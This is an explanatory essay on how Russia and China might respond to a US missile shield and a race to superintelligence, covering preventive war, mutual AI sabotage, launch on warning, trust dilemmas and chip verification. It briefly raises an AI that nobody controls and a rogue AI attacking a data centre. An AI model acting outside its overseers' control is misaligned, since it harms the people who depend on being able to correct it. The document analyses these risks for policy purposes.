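A rival that saw a nationwide shield as a threat could act before the shield worked. It could go to war while its missiles could still get through, sabotage the project, keep its own weapons ready to fire at short notice, or negotiate. Its choice would depend mostly on how likely it thought the shield was to succeed and how much it stood to lose.

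### Why a state might fight while it still can

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes it from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it thinks an enemy is about to attack. Stephen Van Evera thinks war becomes more likely when the balance of power shifts sharply.

Such wars are puzzling because fighting is destructive and both sides could usually do better by making a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, gives the example of a strong state with an 80% chance of defeating a weak one. The weak state could hand over 80% of what they would fight about, and both would avoid the damage of a war. But suppose a new weapon will soon raise the strong state's chances to 99%. It will then have good reason to demand the rest, and no promise it makes today can prevent that.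 Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), treated this as a commitment problem. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism operates in preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks.

A missile shield would create this problem even if its owner meant well. An American president might sincerely promise to use the shield only for defence, but a successor could break the promise, and by then the rival would have lost its main way of punishing the United States.

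Suppose the rival thinks a working American shield would do it 50 units of harm, while a war now would do it 30. If it thinks the shield has a 20% chance of working, the expected harm from waiting is 10, so it waits. At 70%, the expected harm from waiting is 35, so it attacks. The two choices are equally harmful at 60%.

The result depends heavily on the estimated losses from war and from losing the deterrent. An all-out nuclear war would probably be worse than losing a deterrent, and if the loss from war exceeded 50, even certainty about the shield wouldn't justify starting one. The figure of 50 for losing the deterrent is also based on a lasting edge. If the rival expected to defeat the shield within seven months, it might put that loss at 20 and wait. A temporary edge therefore gives a rival less reason for preventive war, unless it fears that the shield's owner would use those months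 to disarm it for good.

Formal models may also exaggerate the danger. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that they predict too many wars because they assume states know how power will shift, when states actually have to estimate it. *Hedging for Better Bets* argues that a declining state can also choose limited containment. This reduces what the rising state gains by faking friendliness, so its cooperation is better evidence that it means no harm.

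In the model in Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014), peace prevails when states can see each other's military investments, because the threat of preventive war deters dangerous ones. When an investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. By this reasoning, a shield's hardware is less likely to cause a mistaken war than the AI behind it, because other states can count rocket launches but can't easily tell from outside a data centre what its computers are working on.

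### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before anyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for such a race is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it succeeded.

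Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do, in which case they aren't racing and the United States has no reason to.
- It hides its progress, which would be difficult because a project of this size needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- Its rivals think they can win, which requires a race so close that the United States might lose.

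If rivals can steal American models, the United States gains little by racing, but rivals that can't steal them have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI in which states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that superintelligence will bring dominance. It is less effective against someone who thinks it only possible, because a state needs much less confidence to start a research project than to start a war. In the example above, the United States might pay for a shield with a 20% chance of being decisive, while China would attack only if it thought the chance was above 60%. The third condition also partly holds for China in 2026, since its models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, but Russia has no such hope of winning.

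### Mutual sabotage

A state that isn't confident enough to start a war might still sabotage its rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this and want governments to build a system of deterrence around it, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would know that if it sought sole control of superintelligence, others would disable its project, so none would try. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would act before its rival's project succeeded. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

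Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity. A rival could start with cyberattacks on data centres, then hire criminals to cut cables, assassinate researchers or fire conventional missiles at power stations. The most severe attack is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would wreck electronics over a large area and could set AI back by years. Today, the United States probably couldn't intercept every missile sent to do this. A working shield might, so a rival considering such an attack would have to carry it out before the shield was ready.

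Suppose we add sabotage to the earlier example and give the rival a loss of 5 for attempting it, which covers the operation, retaliation and a small risk of war. The table adds this to the expected loss from the shield and shows why it matters how well sabotage works.

| Chance that the shield works if nobody interferes | Expected cost of waiting | Sabotage that halves that chance | Sabotage that cuts it by a fifth | War |
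|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 13 | 30 |
| 40% | 20 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 70% | 35 | 22.5 | 33 | 30 |

Effective sabotage becomes worthwhile long before war does, and it harms the rival less than war even at 70%. If sabotage does little, war becomes the rival's least harmful choice at 70%. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

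*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would probably only slow AI development. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to the last good copy of the model. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue at a slower pace.

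Sabotage that only delays the leading state could still be enough to counter a temporary edge. If the United States leads China by seven months and sabotage delays U.S. projects by six, the lead shrinks to one month. China would gain less if the United States slowed Chinese projects in return.

### Red lines and hidden progress

A threat to sabotage a project deters only if its target knows what would trigger the attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, whereas progress towards superintelligence has no obvious equivalent. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at AI doing AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that companies approach this gradually. If AI does 60% of the research this year and 70% next year, no single step may seem worth a confrontation.

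Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also think small acts of sabotage could show a rival that it was close to the line. This is plausible if the rival recognises the sabotage and knows who did it. But sabotage that makes a training run fail looks much like an ordinary fault, and covert sabotage is meant to hide its source.

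Another critic, David Abecassis, worries that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections expect this to take months to years. They also want states to open their data centres to foreign inspection, and to use the threat of sabotage to persuade states that refuse. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to see its rival's progress before it can make the threat credible. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Foreign governments can observe both more easily, but enforcing such a limit would also delay many civilian uses of AI.

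RAND critics led by Iskander Rehman argue that MAIM might not deter. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. It would also reveal its intentions, and others could then justify stronger measures. But stronger measures would come closer to the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

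Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, since China could sabotage American data centres even if nobody had named the strategy. Some of MAIM's measures might make such sabotage less dangerous. Delaney suggests that states that favour MAIM could put data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could also leave the data centres somewhat open to hackers, so that a worried rival wouldn't need missiles. A company or defence ministry seems very unlikely to agree to the second idea.

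Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose power. If it did, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it would respond by delaying American AI at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of the whole sequence is therefore about 25%.

### Keeping missiles ready to fire

A threatened state can also change how it would use its existing weapons, without attacking anyone. The quickest change is to adopt launch on warning. In the earlier example of a rival with 600 warheads, firing a third of them on warning raised the number that got through a first strike and a leaky shield from three to 22. Launch on warning would help much less against a shield that could stop a full attack, because the missiles would still have to get past the interceptors.

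Launch on warning can also start a nuclear war by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered reflected sunlight as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a false alarm. Suppose a state has one serious false alarm a year and a 1% chance of launching in response to each. Its chance of starting an accidental war within ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards launch on warning for some of its forces.

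Leaders who fear they will be killed before they can give an order can delegate launch authority in advance. President Eisenhower did this in the 1950s for some American commanders, in case they couldn't reach him. Delegation makes it harder to disarm a country by killing its leaders, but it increases the number of people who could make a catastrophic mistake. If 20 commanders each had a 0.1% chance of launching wrongly in a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2%. Commanders acting alone would also find it harder to fire together, which would help the rival's missile shield because it copes better with a few missiles at a time.

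Anti-satellite weapons would do more to defeat a shield in space. The system that the CBO priced has 7,800 orbiting interceptors, but only about 20 would be within range of a given launch site at any moment. A rival that destroyed those 20, and the next few to arrive, could open a gap of several minutes for its missiles. It could ignore nearly all the others, so the absentee ratio that makes the shield so expensive would also help the attacker.

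But the United States also relies on satellites to warn it of a nuclear attack. An American president who lost some of them in a crisis might conclude that a first strike was coming. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied this. Such a weapon could disable large numbers of interceptors at once, along with other countries' satellites, including Russia's and China's.

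### How Russia and China have reacted to Golden Dome

Russia and China objected to Golden Dome almost as soon as Trump announced it. In May 2025, about two years before the first planned flight tests of its space-based interceptors, they issued a joint statement calling the programme "deeply destabilizing". That September, President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He said Russia would watch American missile defence plans especially closely, including plans for interceptors in space.

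These statements show that a shield can affect diplomacy before it exists, although both governments would probably have criticised it whatever they privately believed. It is harder to tell whether Golden Dome has changed which weapons they build. Putin announced Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone in 2018, and satellite images revealed China's large new missile silo fields in 2021, more than three years before Trump ordered Golden Dome. China was already worried about American conventional weapons and earlier missile defences, and it may also want an arsenal that suits a great power or helps it in a conflict over Taiwan.

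Golden Dome probably gives both countries another reason to continue, as their earlier reactions to American missile defence suggest. But so far there is little evidence that it has led them to build weapons they would not have built anyway.

### Would both sides prefer to stop?

People who want to race often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma, though they illustrate it with numbers. The table shows what a state receives in each version.

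| | Both hold back | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman present it | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Only the order of the numbers in each row matters for telling the two games apart. But the second row also shows how much trust an agreement might need. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back and *x* the value of racing alone. Holding back is better if

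10*p* > *xp* + (1 − *p*),

which, for *x* below 10, is the same as *p* > 1 ÷ (11 − *x*).

With *x* = 2, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. With *x* = 9, it would need to be more than 50% confident. At 10 or above, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low value because they think it could lead to war, to an AI that nobody controls, or to a small group seizing power at home. A president who expected a reliable shield and a loyal superintelligence would value it much more highly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would bring complete domination, which is another reason to give it a lower value. The disagreement about cooperation is therefore partly about whether the shield would work.

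### Limiting the AI

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to check that both sides were complying. Inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also learn secrets that make the inspected state less safe. Katzke and Futerman cite research suggesting that arms control works best when a military technology looks different from civilian versions and isn't used throughout the economy.

Katzke and Futerman accept that ordinary AI fails this test but think a superintelligence project would pass it, because it would need the very largest data centres. This argument is less convincing in 2026, when companies use such data centres to train commercial models and serve customers. They also concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many smaller sites.

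Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small processor to a chip to report what the chip had been used for, or to stop it from breaking agreed rules. Two countries that distrusted each other could each supply one such processor, and the chip would shut down if the processors disagreed.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips to look for tampering. If they tested one in every 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of *n* altered chips would be

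1 − 0.999^*n*.

If inspectors checked a random 0.1% of chips, they would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips and a 95% chance of detecting 3,000. A state secretly training a superintelligence would need many more chips than that. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a finished model might take only one altered chip, which inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of catching. A state could also use older chips without the extra processor, so the agreement would have to track those too.

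Even a perfectly verified limit on AI would not solve the commitment problem if one side eventually built a superintelligence. Delaney suggests programming American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. The forum post suggests that better lie detectors might help leaders prove they intend to keep their promises. Even with these measures, China would have to trust an American machine with its survival, and the United States might not want to limit itself so tightly.

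### Limiting or sharing the shield

Interceptors would be easier to limit than AI. They have few civilian uses, and other countries can count silos and watch satellites. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on such observation. A modern treaty could allow enough interceptors to stop a few North Korean missiles while leaving Russia and China able to retaliate.

The right number would be hard to find. The CBO's system could engage ten missiles at once, far fewer than China's 547 ICBM and submarine missile launchers. But one Russian submarine carries only 16 missiles. If Moscow feared that a first strike would leave it with a single submarine, even a shield built to stop North Korean missiles would look dangerous.

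In the 1980s, President Reagan offered instead to share SDI with the Soviet Union. According to the American record of the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take this seriously when the United States wouldn't even share milking machines. His doubt was reasonable, because the United States would have had to hand over some of its most advanced technology, and Soviet engineers could have studied it to learn how to defeat the American system.

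Shared shields might not make a crisis safer. Suppose two states have 600 warheads each, a first strike destroys 95% of the other side's weapons, and both have shields with 10% leakage. A state that waits would be hit by 60 warheads, while one that strikes first would be hit by three. Without shields, the figures would be 600 and 30. Striking first cuts the number of hits by 95% in both cases, but a reckless leader might accept three warheads and would be much less likely to accept 30. Sharing would therefore be most useful if the shields were nearly perfect or if both sides first made their weapons harder to destroy.

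### The state of arms control

Nothing has replaced New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until February 2026. Russia had already stopped cooperating with inspections before the treaty lapsed. When it did, Trump said he wanted experts to work on a new, modernised treaty instead of extending the old one. He has also wanted to include China, which has long refused on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller.

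Talks about AI have made more progress, at least on paper. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed in September to a channel for AI incidents and to what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They planned to hold the next exchange by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

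A channel for incidents could help if a rogue AI or a criminal group attacked a data centre and one government blamed the other. But it doesn't limit AI or interceptors, and it doesn't include Russia, even though Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might be the most tempted by preventive war.

An American president confident of a long lead would have little reason to give up a shield. One who thought the lead might last only seven months, or who worried about losing control of the AI, would have more to gain from an agreement, though critics at home could still accuse him of throwing away an advantage. China's leaders might refuse any limit they thought would keep them behind. They would find it especially hard to accept a cap at their present stockpile, a sixth of America's, unless the United States also agreed to limit the interceptors that could make it useless.
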